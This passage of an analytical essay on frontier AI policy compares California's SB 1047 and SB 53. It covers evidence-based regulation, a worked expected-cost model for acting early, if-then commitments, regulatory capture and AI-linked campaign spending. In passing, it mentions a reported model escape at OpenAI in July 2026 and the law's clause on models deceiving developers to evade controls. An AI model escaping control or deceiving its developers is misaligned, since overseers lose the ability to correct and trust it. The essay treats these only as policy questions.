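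Newsom vetoed the bill five days later. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe," but added that any California law "must be based on empirical evidence and science." On its own, the second remark means only that lawmakers should use the best evidence, but as a reason for a veto, it also implied that the evidence was too weak to justify this bill.

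Newsom's more specific complaint was better. The bill selected models by size and cost, so it could miss a small but dangerous model while burdening harmless uses of a large one. Legislators could have answered that complaint by changing which models the bill covered, without waiting for more proof of danger.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, rejected the suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis. In a statement published by the California State Senate, he said the companies acknowledged that the risks were real and rapidly increasing. Transformer conceded that the critics were broadly right about the record, since nobody had yet seen AI help an amateur design a biological weapon. But it said that only an actual catastrophe would provide conclusive evidence of the danger.

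### What SB 53 required instead

After the veto, Newsom asked three academic and policy leaders to prepare a report on how California should govern AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) shares its lead writer and several contributors with the 2024 paper. It defines evidence broadly to include simulations, deliberate attempts to make models misbehave, and comparisons with other industries. It argues that people could reliably predict that a nuclear weapon would do great damage without seeing one explode.

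The report also found that the evidence had grown since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. So waiting had brought better evidence, at least about what models could do, and no catastrophe had happened.

Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) cites the California report and repeats its call for a "robust and transparent evidence environment." The law places its heaviest duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

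| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Allowed, but the developer must follow its own published safety framework and report its risk assessments |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down fully | No such duty |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None, though the framework must cover the use of outside assessors |
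| Reporting incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| Largest fine | 10% of the model's computing cost for a first violation that causes harm or an imminent threat, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as starting with structured transparency and building the evidence that later regulation would need. The law does produce some of that evidence. Developers must publish a report with each new frontier model, and the largest must also send California summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The state will publish anonymised information about incidents every year from January 2027.

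In other ways, though, SB 53 collects less evidence than SB 1047, the bill Newsom rejected for not being evidence-based enough. SB 1047 would have required yearly audits and test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. An early draft of SB 53 included audits from 2030, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), but the final law does not.

The two texts also define incidents differently. SB 1047 would have required a developer to report any case where a model acting on its own initiative demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An escape like the one at OpenAI in July 2026 might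 therefore fall outside the law. This gap is serious because the law is meant to produce evidence, and near misses are the best warning available before a disaster.

### What the two camps propose

The 2024 paper by Bommasani and colleagues starts from the premise that scientists understand AI's risks poorly. It argues that a major law based on poor understanding may do more harm than good, so governments should require strong evidence before committing to one. Meanwhile, they should fund research, particularly on marginal risk, which is the risk AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. The paper also recommends more transparency, early-warning tests, reports of harm after release and stronger defences, such as more secure computer systems.

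In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues turn much of this into policy recommendations. They recommend legal protection for whistleblowers and for outside researchers who test models. They would also require developers to report a narrow set of harms at first, and let users report voluntarily. Starting with too broad a definition of harm could cause officials to miss serious cases among thousands of trivial ones.

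Casper and colleagues start from a different premise, that the existing evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose, and researchers study what they can easily measure. For example, researchers can catch a chatbot insulting an ethnic group more easily than they can detect subtler bias in how it describes people. A government that acts only on existing evidence will keep neglecting whatever is hard to study.

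A good record can also mislead people about rare disasters. Casper and his co-authors note that the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. A shuttle with a 7.4% chance of disaster on every flight would still have about a 50% chance of completing nine flights safely. Nine successes are therefore weak evidence that the risk is tolerable. A few years without an AI catastrophe are even weaker evidence about models much more capable than those in use during those years.

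The paper's main proposal depends on a distinction between substantive and process rules. A substantive rule limits what a developer may do, for instance by banning the release of certain models. A process rule governs how the developer works, for instance by requiring it to document its tests. Casper and his co-authors accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the rule will help produce the missing evidence.

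"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" lists 15 policy goals for gathering evidence about AI risks, including registering frontier models, reporting incidents, outside risk assessments and records of computing use. By its count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 by February 2025, and the United States only one, a government institute for AI safety. None of the seven jurisdictions it covers let courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its peers. SB 1047 would have directed courts to consider such a comparison, which might have encouraged companies to compete on safety by making it risky to be the least careful.

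The two camps are close on most practical questions. Both want developers to disclose more, outsiders to test models, and someone to collect reports of harm. The 2024 paper's high standard applies to "highly committal" policy, which presumably means something like a release ban rather than a reporting requirement. But the paper never defines the phrase, so anyone who dislikes a modest rule can argue that it must meet the same standard.

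Casper and his co-authors disagree more with the California report about how to choose which companies a rule covers. The report warns against relying on training compute alone, because it predicts risk poorly. They reply that for a process rule the worst result is some unnecessary paperwork. They also criticise the 2024 paper's milestones as "unworkably vague." One milestone was a taxonomy of AI risks, which researchers had already published when the paper came out. Unless someone specifies what evidence would be enough, a demand for more can delay policy indefinitely.

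### Whether AI resembles tobacco and oil

Both camps cite industries that exploited demands for more evidence. By the mid-1950s, several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and an American Cancer Society study had found a 52% higher death rate among smokers. According to the California report, tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm, but they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. "Doubt is our product," one executive said. Cigarette packs carried no federal warning until 1966, and the companies successfully lobbied to limit it to a single mild line.

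Oil companies knew about a harm that was still mostly in the future. In 1968, a report commissioned by their trade association linked rising carbon dioxide to warming, melting ice caps and rising seas. ExxonMobil's scientists later predicted global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections speculative.

Like the tobacco and oil companies, AI developers know things about their products that the public does not. METR thought less of Anthropic's monitoring after seeing examples that were missing from the public report. But AI companies have not generally denied the danger. Amodei openly says that AI might destroy humanity, and no tobacco executive of the 1950s said anything similar about cigarettes. Bommasani and colleagues say they do not mean to suggest that AI companies share the tobacco and oil companies' motives. Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*,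 accepts that AI companies' openness about the danger limits the comparison, but suggests a cynical explanation for it: company leaders who stress the danger may persuade regulators that only they can manage it.

Another difference matters more for policy. Tobacco companies were hiding the answer to whether smoking kills. Smoking had already killed enough people for researchers to count the deaths, so opening the companies' files would have largely settled the question. AI developers probably don't know whether a future model will escape human control. Their files might contain useful evidence, such as failed tests and engineers' worries, but wouldn't settle that question. Disclosure should help most with things the companies can already measure, such as how often their safeguards fail.

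The oil comparison fits better here, because it also involved predicting damage before it happened. But climate scientists could rely on well-understood physics and check their forecasts against the temperature each year, while nobody has an equally tested theory of how advanced AI will behave.

The climate case shows that a government can act sensibly on a forecast. The Stern Review, which the British government commissioned, estimated that unchecked warming would eventually cost at least 5% of global GDP a year, while cutting emissions would cost about 1%. On those figures, cutting emissions would pay for itself if it averted just a fifth of the estimated damage. For AI, nobody has produced estimates of similar quality for either the damage or the cost of preventing it.

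Casper and colleagues also invite readers to guess which of several quotations came from the AI debate and which from opponents of action on tobacco and climate. The quotations do sound alike, but the doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it lacked adequate evidence on smoking was speaking a year after the Surgeon General had formally linked cigarettes to lung cancer. Lofgren and her colleagues were roughly right when they wrote in 2024 that there was little evidence of mass casualties from AI. Readers therefore have to check the evidence to tell whether such a statement is an excuse or a fair description.

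These comparisons also come from a biased sample, since people remember the warnings that proved correct better than those that did not. In 1977, for example, American regulators proposed banning the sweetener saccharin after studies found bladder cancer in rats that were fed it. Congress blocked the ban, required a warning label and ordered more research. Scientists eventually concluded that saccharin caused tumours in rats through a mechanism that does not apply to people, and Congress dropped the label in 2000. The label did much less damage than a mistaken ban would have done, and it gave researchers time to study the risk.

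### A worked decision

A simple example shows when a government should act before the evidence is in. Suppose a harm of 1,000 has a 20% chance of being real, and a rule would prevent it completely. The government could first pay 5 for a study that settles whether the harm is real. But if it is real, there is a 25% chance that it occurs before the study is finished. The rule would then come too late, so nobody would pay for it.

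If the rule costs 10, acting now costs 10. Studying first costs

5 + 0.2 × (0.25 × 1,000 + 0.75 × 10) = 56.5.

The government pays for the study in any case. If the harm is real, the government either adopts the rule in time or suffers the harm. The table gives the expected cost of each choice for a cheap rule and an expensive one.

| | Rule costs 10 | Rule costs 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 10 | 300 |
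| Study first | 56.5 | 100 |
| Never act | 200 | 200 |

The government should adopt the cheap rule immediately, even though the harm is probably not real, and study the harm before deciding on the expensive one. With these numbers, acting now is best if the rule costs less than about 65, and studying first is best if it costs between about 65 and 967. Above that, the rule is not worth adopting even if the study confirms the danger, given the cost of the study and the risk of delay.

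So it makes sense to adopt cheap rules early, but to wait for strong evidence before adopting many expensive ones. A larger harm can justify adopting an expensive rule sooner. If the harm is 10,000 instead of 1,000, studying first costs 550 and the expensive rule costs 300, so the government should act now. Someone who believes that AI could kill most people can therefore rationally support a costly rule on weak evidence, though the case for the rule then depends on whether the 20% is believable.

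The speed of the study also matters. If there is only a 1% chance that the harm occurs before the study ends, studying costs about 9, and the government should wait for the results before adopting even the cheap rule. But some studies never settle the question. If this one could not, a government that refused to act without proof would pay 5 for the study and still expect to lose 200 to the harm, which is worse than if it had ignored the problem.

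Competition gives policymakers reasons both to act early and to wait for more evidence. When developers release stronger models faster, researchers have less time to finish a study before a harm occurs, which favours acting early. But a rule that binds only some developers may cost more if their customers can move to a rival it doesn't cover, which favours waiting.

### Imagined harms and cheap rules

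The case for early action depends on numbers that nobody knows. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton researchers whom Casper and colleagues quote, say that estimating the probability of catastrophe from advanced AI "is not meaningful," because there are no past cases to calibrate the estimate. If they are right, an advocate can justify almost any rule by imagining a large enough disaster. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a million outweighs a certain loss of 300, but the advocate could have made up both the probability and the size of the larger loss.

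This is a good reason to distrust precise estimates, but a government that declines to estimate the risk still has to decide whether to act. If it permanently rejects a rule that costs 10 and would prevent a harm of 1,000, it is acting as if the chance of that harm were below 1%, and it should have to defend that figure too.

Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants governments to keep to existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risks. His concern is reasonable, because a law against information that anyone can find with a search engine would achieve little. But California's legislators had largely addressed it in SB 1047 and SB 53, which both exclude harms from information that people could get elsewhere.

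Those who worry about regulating imagined harms are usually told that policy can start with disclosure. Reporting rules cost companies little, and developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to do much of what the rules would require. If the harms turn out to be imaginary, the companies will have spent some time on unnecessary paperwork. The rules also provide the evidence that opponents of regulation ask for.

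This reply is mostly right, but it can be overstated. Unlike the cheap rule in the worked example, a disclosure rule usually doesn't prevent the harm. A company can publish an accurate report about a dangerous model and then release the model anyway. Seat belts are closer to the rule in the example. The California report cites an estimate that they have saved more than 8,900 American lives a year over four decades, without making cars any less useful. Few AI safeguards are as cheap and as clearly effective.

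A disclosure rule is justified only if it produces evidence soon enough to outweigh its cost. In the worked example, suppose that the rule costs 10, prevents no harm by itself, and reduces the chance that a real harm occurs before the evidence arrives from 25% to 10%. The expected cost of studying before adopting the expensive rule falls from 100 to 89, including the cost of disclosure. Disclosure is worthwhile as long as it lowers the chance of harm occurring first from 25% to below about 18%.

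A disclosure rule that only requires what companies already publish would not pass this test, even if it cost little. A rule would do more good if it applied to a company like xAI, which published its safety framework six months late, or if it stopped the other companies from dropping their reports when these became inconvenient.

Companies also have reasons to avoid putting bad news in writing. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning businesses that if an engineer emails a supervisor about a possible design flaw, an opposing lawyer may later use the email in court. A legal duty to document dangers counteracts this incentive, but only if the law says which tests a company must run. SB 53 largely leaves the choice of tests to each company's own framework, so a company that promises only a few will have little to report.

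Opponents also fear that reporting rules will lead to stricter ones. Casper and his co-authors accept that this could happen, but say it would be because the evidence had persuaded legislators. That is a strong answer to anyone who wants policy to follow the evidence.

### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment requires a developer to take specified actions if a model has a specified capability. This lets people agree on a rule before they agree that it is needed. In an example Transformer takes from Karnofsky, the capability is standing in for an expert adviser on making chemical or biological weapons. The developer must then have safeguards strong enough that a determined person could not get such advice from the model and terrorists would be very unlikely to steal its weights.

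Someone who thinks models will never have this ability can accept the commitment because they expect it to require almost nothing beyond the testing, while someone who expects the ability next year gets a rule that is ready in time. Bommasani and colleagues (2024) similarly propose a blueprint that matches possible conditions to policy responses. They hope experts who can't agree on how likely an event is may still agree on what to do if it happens.

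If-then commitments also save time. Transformer raises the concern that legislation might take another 24 months after a model crosses a dangerous threshold. If having the expensive rule ready in advance halves the 25% chance that the harm strikes first, the expected cost of studying first falls from 100 to 82.5, and nobody has to impose the rule for a harm that may not exist.

Governments could leave these commitments to the companies, make companies write and obey their own, or write the commitments themselves. Transformer prefers the second, because companies under competitive pressure break voluntary promises and officials don't yet know enough to write good thresholds. SB 53 works roughly this way. Its weakness is that companies can still rewrite their promises. They have to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change, but the law doesn't require the justification to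 be good.

The events of 2026 exposed a deeper problem with if-then commitments, which is that somebody has to decide when the "if" has come true. Anthropic said in February that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and Karnofsky described the pressure on staff to conclude that it had not. If-then commitments therefore leave open how much evidence is enough, and the company's own staff may settle that question in private when they decide whether the trigger has been met.

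The wording of the trigger therefore matters a great deal. Anthropic turned on its stricter protections in May 2025 because it could not rule out that a model needed them, which is a low standard of evidence. If it had waited for proof that the model could help someone build a weapon, the protections might have come much later. The worked example suggests requiring stronger evidence for more burdensome responses. "Cannot rule it out" is a sensible trigger for extra filters or better security. A pause of many months should usually need stronger evidence, unless the possible harm is so large, or could come so quickly, that waiting for that evidence would be riskier than pausing.

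## Whether companies can capture safety rules and the experts behind them

A company that decides when its own safeguards apply can choose a condition that will rarely be met. It may also know better than anyone else what the condition should be. Governments face the same problem when they write rules for frontier AI, because many of the people best able to advise them work for the companies those rules would cover.

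Regulatory capture means steering rules or regulators away from the public's interests and toward those of a regulated group or another interested party. The economist George Stigler made the idea famous in 1971 by arguing that industries acquire regulation and design it mainly for their own benefit. For instance, established firms might support a costly licence because newcomers can't afford it. People now also use the term when an industry weakens or blocks a rule.

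### What would show capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that observers diagnose capture far too easily. In a letter from 1892, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law behind the new federal railroad commission, because he expected the commission to satisfy the public while hardly supervising anyone. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as favourite evidence of capture, but it is only a prediction by a lawyer with a stake in the matter and doesn't show what the commission did.

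Carpenter and Moss ask anyone who alleges capture to provide:

- an account of the public interest that is specific enough for someone to prove it wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's;
- deliberate action by the industry that could plausibly have caused a good part of the shift.

If a safety rule benefits the industry, that alone is weak evidence that companies captured it, since almost every rule benefits someone. Seat belt laws, for example, save lives and also benefit the companies that make seat belts.

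Lobbying is an attempt to influence policy, and it may fail or even improve the policy, so it does not by itself show capture. Regulators and companies can also honestly agree. Suppose a regulator adopts a developer's own test for biological risk. If independent scientists think it is the best test available, the regulator has taken good advice. There would be strong evidence of capture if those scientists had instead warned that the test missed obvious dangers, and emails showed that the developer pressed for it because its models would pass.

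The hardest part of judging whether companies have captured a rule is usually establishing what the public interest is. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts in early 2024 and heard 14 goals for AI regulation, from preventing harm to competitiveness. People who rank these goals differently will disagree about whether a rule has been captured.

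Definitions of capture also differ on whether it requires intent. An official who spends years among AI engineers might come to share their optimism without anyone having planned it. Carpenter and Moss would not call this capture, though they admit that their definition may miss some cases. Wei and colleagues don't require intent. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes a much broader definition that covers any process by which special interests affect what the state does. By that definition, a charity that persuades a senator to fund cancer research has captured the senator, so the word no longer implies that anything went wrong.

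Carpenter and Moss call capture weak if the public is still better off with the rule than without it, and strong if the public would gain from scrapping or completely replacing it. California's SB 53 lost a planned audit requirement before it passed. If companies got it removed against the public interest, that would be weak capture, and the remedy would be to restore the audits rather than repeal the law. Near the end of their book, they write that older, more extreme diagnoses of capture no longer have compelling evidence behind them.

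### How companies influence officials

Money is the most visible route to capture. Companies and their associations employed 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023, according to a count cited by Wei and colleagues. Senior European Commission officials held 77% of their registered AI meetings that year with the industry. These figures measure access to policymakers, but not how much that access changed the rules. Some companies also support regulation in public and resist it in private, so their public statements are a poor guide to what they ask policymakers for.

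The experts talked more about control of information. Agenda-setting, or influence over which problems officials discuss, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, while only four experts thought donations and gifts were important. A company can set the agenda by offering its own safety policy as the model for a law, or by moving the debate onto technical details. A former congressional staffer compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. *Law Proofing the Future* lists rapid innovation, concentrated resources and an industry that knows more than its regulator as conditions that favour capture, and AI has all three.

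When government officials move to AI companies, the companies gain contacts as well as expertise. Cédric O, a former senior French official, co-founded the developer Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. The top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. But a government that hired nobody from the industry would understand AI less well. The experts disagreed about how much these moves mattered.

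Shared assumptions are the hardest influence to detect. Even when nobody offers them anything, officials may defer to engineers who say that only people who build AI understand it, or they may enjoy being close to a famous chief executive. But none of the experts suggested that regulators had come to identify with the AI industry, as some financial regulators did with banks.

Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think companies had captured American AI policy. The interviews took place before any state had passed a frontier AI law, so there was little to capture. The study also excluded anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models, so it lacks the developers' own account of their lobbying.

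### Company access to European codes and standards

While European legislators negotiated the AI Act in 2023, companies tried to widen an exemption for open-source models and to raise the computing threshold above which a model counts as advanced. They partly succeeded. The final Act exempts many open models, but not the most capable ones, from some paperwork. This is weak evidence of capture because the exemption has a reasonable public justification. Anyone can examine an open model, so its developer's documents matter less.

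In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how developers can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Independent experts led the drafting, and hundreds of companies, academics and campaign groups could comment. Developers also had separate workshops with the drafters, which gave them better access than most of their critics had. To show capture, someone would have to compare the drafts, find a duty that the drafters weakened without a good public reason, and trace the change to a developer's request.

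OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. Meta's refusal suggests that the developers did not jointly write the code to suit themselves. But the code asks for a safety framework much like those the leading developers already had. The former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to copy their existing practices, because they would have to change little and their competitors would have to adopt the same practices.

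Companies may have even more influence over technical standards. European standards bodies are turning the Act's requirements for high-risk uses into detailed standards, and many committee members work for companies that can afford to pay for their time. One of the 17 experts suggested that some companies could be deliberately slowing such work. The Commission later proposed postponing the high-risk rules because the standards were not ready, so a delaying tactic would have worked. However, standards committees are often slow, and one person's suspicion does not establish intent. Dated proposals and attendance records from the committees would be better evidence.

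### What AI money bought in the 2026 elections

Campaign spending in the United States is easier to trace. Much of it comes from super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they act independently of the candidates. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The $250 million figure in some headlines includes about $170 million from the cryptocurrency industry, according to White (2026) in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*.

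The AI money came from two opposed networks. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, traced their spending through federal records.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation, with one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Main known donors | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Dario Amodei, $1 million; Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit |
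| Spending on Alex Bores's primary in New York | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

Anthropic said the nonprofit could not spend its gift on elections, but a gift that covers a group's other costs can free other donors' money for campaigns. Some of Leading the Future's money was also hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis, reports that the network sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules, and the network did not respond to Sledge's request for comment.

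Bores, a state legislator, had co-written New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act. Sledge puts the two networks' spending on his race at $21.3 million, slightly below the total implied by Stan's figures. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. If Leading the Future's money decided the race, it defeated an author of AI regulation but did not elect an opponent of it. Legislators elsewhere might still decide that writing an AI law is too risky, and there is no way to count the bills they don't introduce as a result.

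In the general election, Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. Super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline." In the closest races, most Republicans supported by either network lost. Democrats won both houses of Congress, so these losses are weak evidence of what voters think of frontier safety. Many voters were probably more concerned about data centres, which they rejected in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

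Win rates can exaggerate a network's influence. White found that candidates backed by Fairshake, the crypto network that served as a model for the AI groups, won all 74 races where they were the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

None of this spending amounts to capture yet by Carpenter and Moss's test, because neither network has obtained a law with it. California, New York and Illinois now have laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier*. If Congress overrode these laws without replacing them with anything comparable, Leading the Future's spending would be good evidence of deliberate action. The group's critics would still have to show that the public was worse off, since a single national rulebook also has advantages.

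### Safety rules as a barrier to rivals

Critics in Washington and Beijing accuse the leading developers of wanting rules that smaller companies can't afford. When Amodei called for slower AI development in September 2026, David Sacks described the proposal as "a regulatory capture." *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, makes the same case at length. One of the researchers the newspaper interviewed, Liu Dian of Fudan University, said that established companies could absorb the cost of tests and audits while later entrants would struggle.

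The newspaper also argued that Anthropic's behaviour contradicted its words. Amodei's essay appeared the day after the company's plans for a share offering became public. Anthropic had recently agreed to buy $35 billion of computing power from one supplier and $45 billion from another.

Others have suggested further motives. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* points out that a slowdown could head off harsher laws, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on artificial superintelligence, and give companies time to earn back their spending. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that American labs are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode their commercial lead.

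A fixed cost weighs more heavily on a smaller company. If safety tests cost $25 million, Astral Codex Ten's rough guess, they would take 5% of annual revenue at a company with revenue of $500 million, but 0.05% at one with $50 billion. However, a start-up with revenue of $50 million would fall well below SB 53's $500 million threshold and avoid the law's heaviest duties, while its largest rivals would pay for them. The argument about fixed costs therefore applies much better to companies just above the threshold than to start-ups.

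Some of the political spending also contradicts the charge. If safety rules mainly protected the leading companies, OpenAI's president would have had a reason to fund Public First, but he funded its opponent. The use of AI policy against competitors came up in only three of the interviews by Wei and colleagues. One expert dismissed the idea, saying that regulatory barriers hardly matter beside the cost of a billion-dollar training run. Another said that AI companies had not yet commercialised their products successfully, which is no longer true. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that large technology companies have often exploited existing rules instead of seeking new barriers.

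Start-up founders and investors welcomed the White House's hands-off approach in October 2026, according to KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself*. But small companies would probably welcome light rules whether or not larger rivals were trying to use safety rules against them.

Anthropic has since delayed its next training run, which partly addresses the Global Times's complaint. Anthropic's computing contracts are weaker evidence than the newspaper suggests, because the company also needs chips to serve customers and test its models, but the contracts do give it a strong financial reason not to slow down for long. The Global Times isn't neutral either, since the restrictions it criticises would hurt Chinese developers.

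The accusation of regulatory capture is most plausible for open-weight models. A rule that required developers to be able to withdraw any dangerous model would in practice ban open weights, and Anthropic has never released an open-weight model. In July 2026, Nvidia organised an open letter defending open-weight models. OpenAI and Google signed it a few days late, after their absence had become news, and Anthropic did not sign. Anthropic says it opposes a ban, but Mike Masnick of the blog Techdirt argues that it wants to ban everything that makes these models good. Nvidia has a commercial interest too, because people who run open models need chips.

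A restriction on open weights could hurt Anthropic's rivals and also protect the public. One way to tell which purpose shaped it is to look for parts that burden rivals without reducing danger. For example, a rule against publishing the weights of models that had failed a test for biological risk would be easier to defend than a rule against publishing those of any model above a certain size. If a company insisted on the broader rule when the narrower one was just as safe, that would be evidence that it wanted to hold back its rivals.

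### Appeals to innovation and sound science

Companies also face the opposite accusation, that they use talk of innovation and evidence to block rules. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) studied 100 news articles from around the final AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits. It found 249 cases that fitted one of 27 patterns of corporate capture. Claims that regulation stifles innovation or is mere red tape were among the most common patterns.

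This shows that companies often argue that rules stifle innovation, but not that the argument led to capture. Some rules do stifle innovation, so treating the argument as a sign of capture assumes that it is wrong. A proper test would have to identify the rules that changed and show that the changes harmed the public.

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses. Tran and colleagues think this conflicts with the industry's calls for evidence-based policy, which they describe as a potential delay tactic.

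The result is awkward for the industry, but citations are a rough measure of evidence. A company that describes its own unpublished tests may tell a regulator more than a long list of references, but those tests don't count as citations. The businesses that demanded strong evidence may also not be the ones that cited little. Businesses may also leave the documented arguments to their trade associations, which cited legal sources about three times as often as individual businesses did.

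The study gives little support to the idea that companies use public comments to overwhelm regulators with technical material. Businesses were also not unusually likely to cite their own work. More than half of all self-citations came from 38 organisations, including 13 civil society groups and 10 businesses. However, 64% of the research that businesses cited from their own work had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38.5% for universities.

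A better test of a company's sincerity would be to compare the evidence it requires for different policies. A company that wants proof of harm before it accepts a reporting rule should also want proof of benefit before it supports a subsidy for itself or an export ban that hurts its competitors. A large difference would suggest that the company was using "sound science" as an excuse.

It is hard to tell whether industry capture explains California's change from SB 1047 to SB 53, even though much of the record is public. OpenAI and Meta opposed the stricter SB 1047, and the state ended up with weaker rules. But Governor Newsom also had a sound objection to selecting models by size, and academics had separately asked for better evidence. Showing capture would require records that lobbying, rather than these arguments, changed his mind.

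### Funders and the safety community

Groups other than companies could also capture AI policy. Carpenter and Moss note that activists may value safety more than the public does, and could shift a rule toward their own preferences. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* adds that professions AI might threaten, such as teaching and law, could also capture policy.

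Critics make this charge most often against a small network of donors and researchers who worry about catastrophic risk. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, has funded much of the research on these risks, mostly with money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Politico reported in 2023 that the organization had also funded fellowships for AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky later joined Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei.

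Wei and colleagues describe paying for government posts as a way for companies to gain influence, and foundations can gain influence the same way. A close-knit community can also make expert agreement look stronger than it is. If five experts say a model is dangerous, but they learned that view from one another and depend on the same foundation for grants, a legislator who consults them may hear little more than one opinion. Their agreement would be good evidence if they had reached it independently.

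Defenders of the funders can reply that foundations don't sell AI and usually gain no money from safety rules. This is a good defence against an accusation of greed, but the personal ties to Anthropic complicate this defence, and people can also bend policy toward their beliefs. A better defence is that many people outside this network share its concerns. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed the July 2026 petition, although a slowdown might reduce the value of their shares. Researchers inside the network also criticise one another and Anthropic.

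The charge is also difficult to support under Carpenter and Moss's test. Most Americans in the September 2026 poll favoured slowing AI development, while the state laws mostly require disclosure. Polls don't settle what is in the public's interest, but it is hard to argue that safety advocates have pushed policy far beyond what the public wants.

Excluding philanthropic money would leave many researchers more dependent on companies. Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding and more technical expertise inside government. Until these exist, officials could ask advisers to disclose their grants, and could also seek out people who don't depend on the same donors.

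### What a motive does to an argument

Nearly everyone in these disputes gains something from their position, including people who accuse others of capture. Wei and colleagues question whether some accusations by companies are sincere, and cite Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm that provided much of Leading the Future's money, as an example.

A company's motive for making a claim does not make the claim false. Anthropic gains if people think open weights are dangerous, and Mistral gains if people think they are safe. If a motive made a claim false, open weights would be neither dangerous nor safe. People can check whether a downloaded model can be recalled, and they do not have to trust either company to do so.

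Motive matters more when a company asks people to take its word for something, such as the result of an unpublished test. A listener can update a belief with the formula

new odds = old odds × (chance of the statement if it is true ÷ chance of the statement if it is false).

Suppose a listener thinks a danger has a 20% chance of being real, or odds of 1 to 4. The table uses invented figures to show how much that estimate should change when different speakers say the danger is real.

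| Speaker | Chance of saying so if the danger is real | Chance of saying so if it isn't | Listener's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with no stake | 80% | 10% | 67% |
| Company that would gain from a rule | 95% | 70% | 25% |
| Company that would lose from a rule | 40% | 2% | 83% |

A warning from a company that would gain from a rule barely changes the listener's estimate of the danger, because the company would probably have given the same warning whether or not the danger was real. But the company's motive is no reason to lower that estimate below 20%, and critics are wrong to treat a self-interested warning as evidence of safety.

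AI companies are often hard to place in a single row, because a company's warning about its own model can also be an advertisement. Anthropic's admission that its biological filters had not covered contractors' chats is fairly close to the bottom row, while its warnings about Chinese models are closer to the middle one. A company can make its motive matter less by publishing its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them.

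## Whether governments act on scientific advice about AI

Governments that don't want to rely on a company's account of its own tests can consult scientists outside the company, and several official bodies now offer such advice. Their influence is hard to judge because a government will readily cite advice that supports what it already plans to do. Cases where scientists advise caution and the government wants to move quickly are a better test.

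### Two reports that make no recommendations

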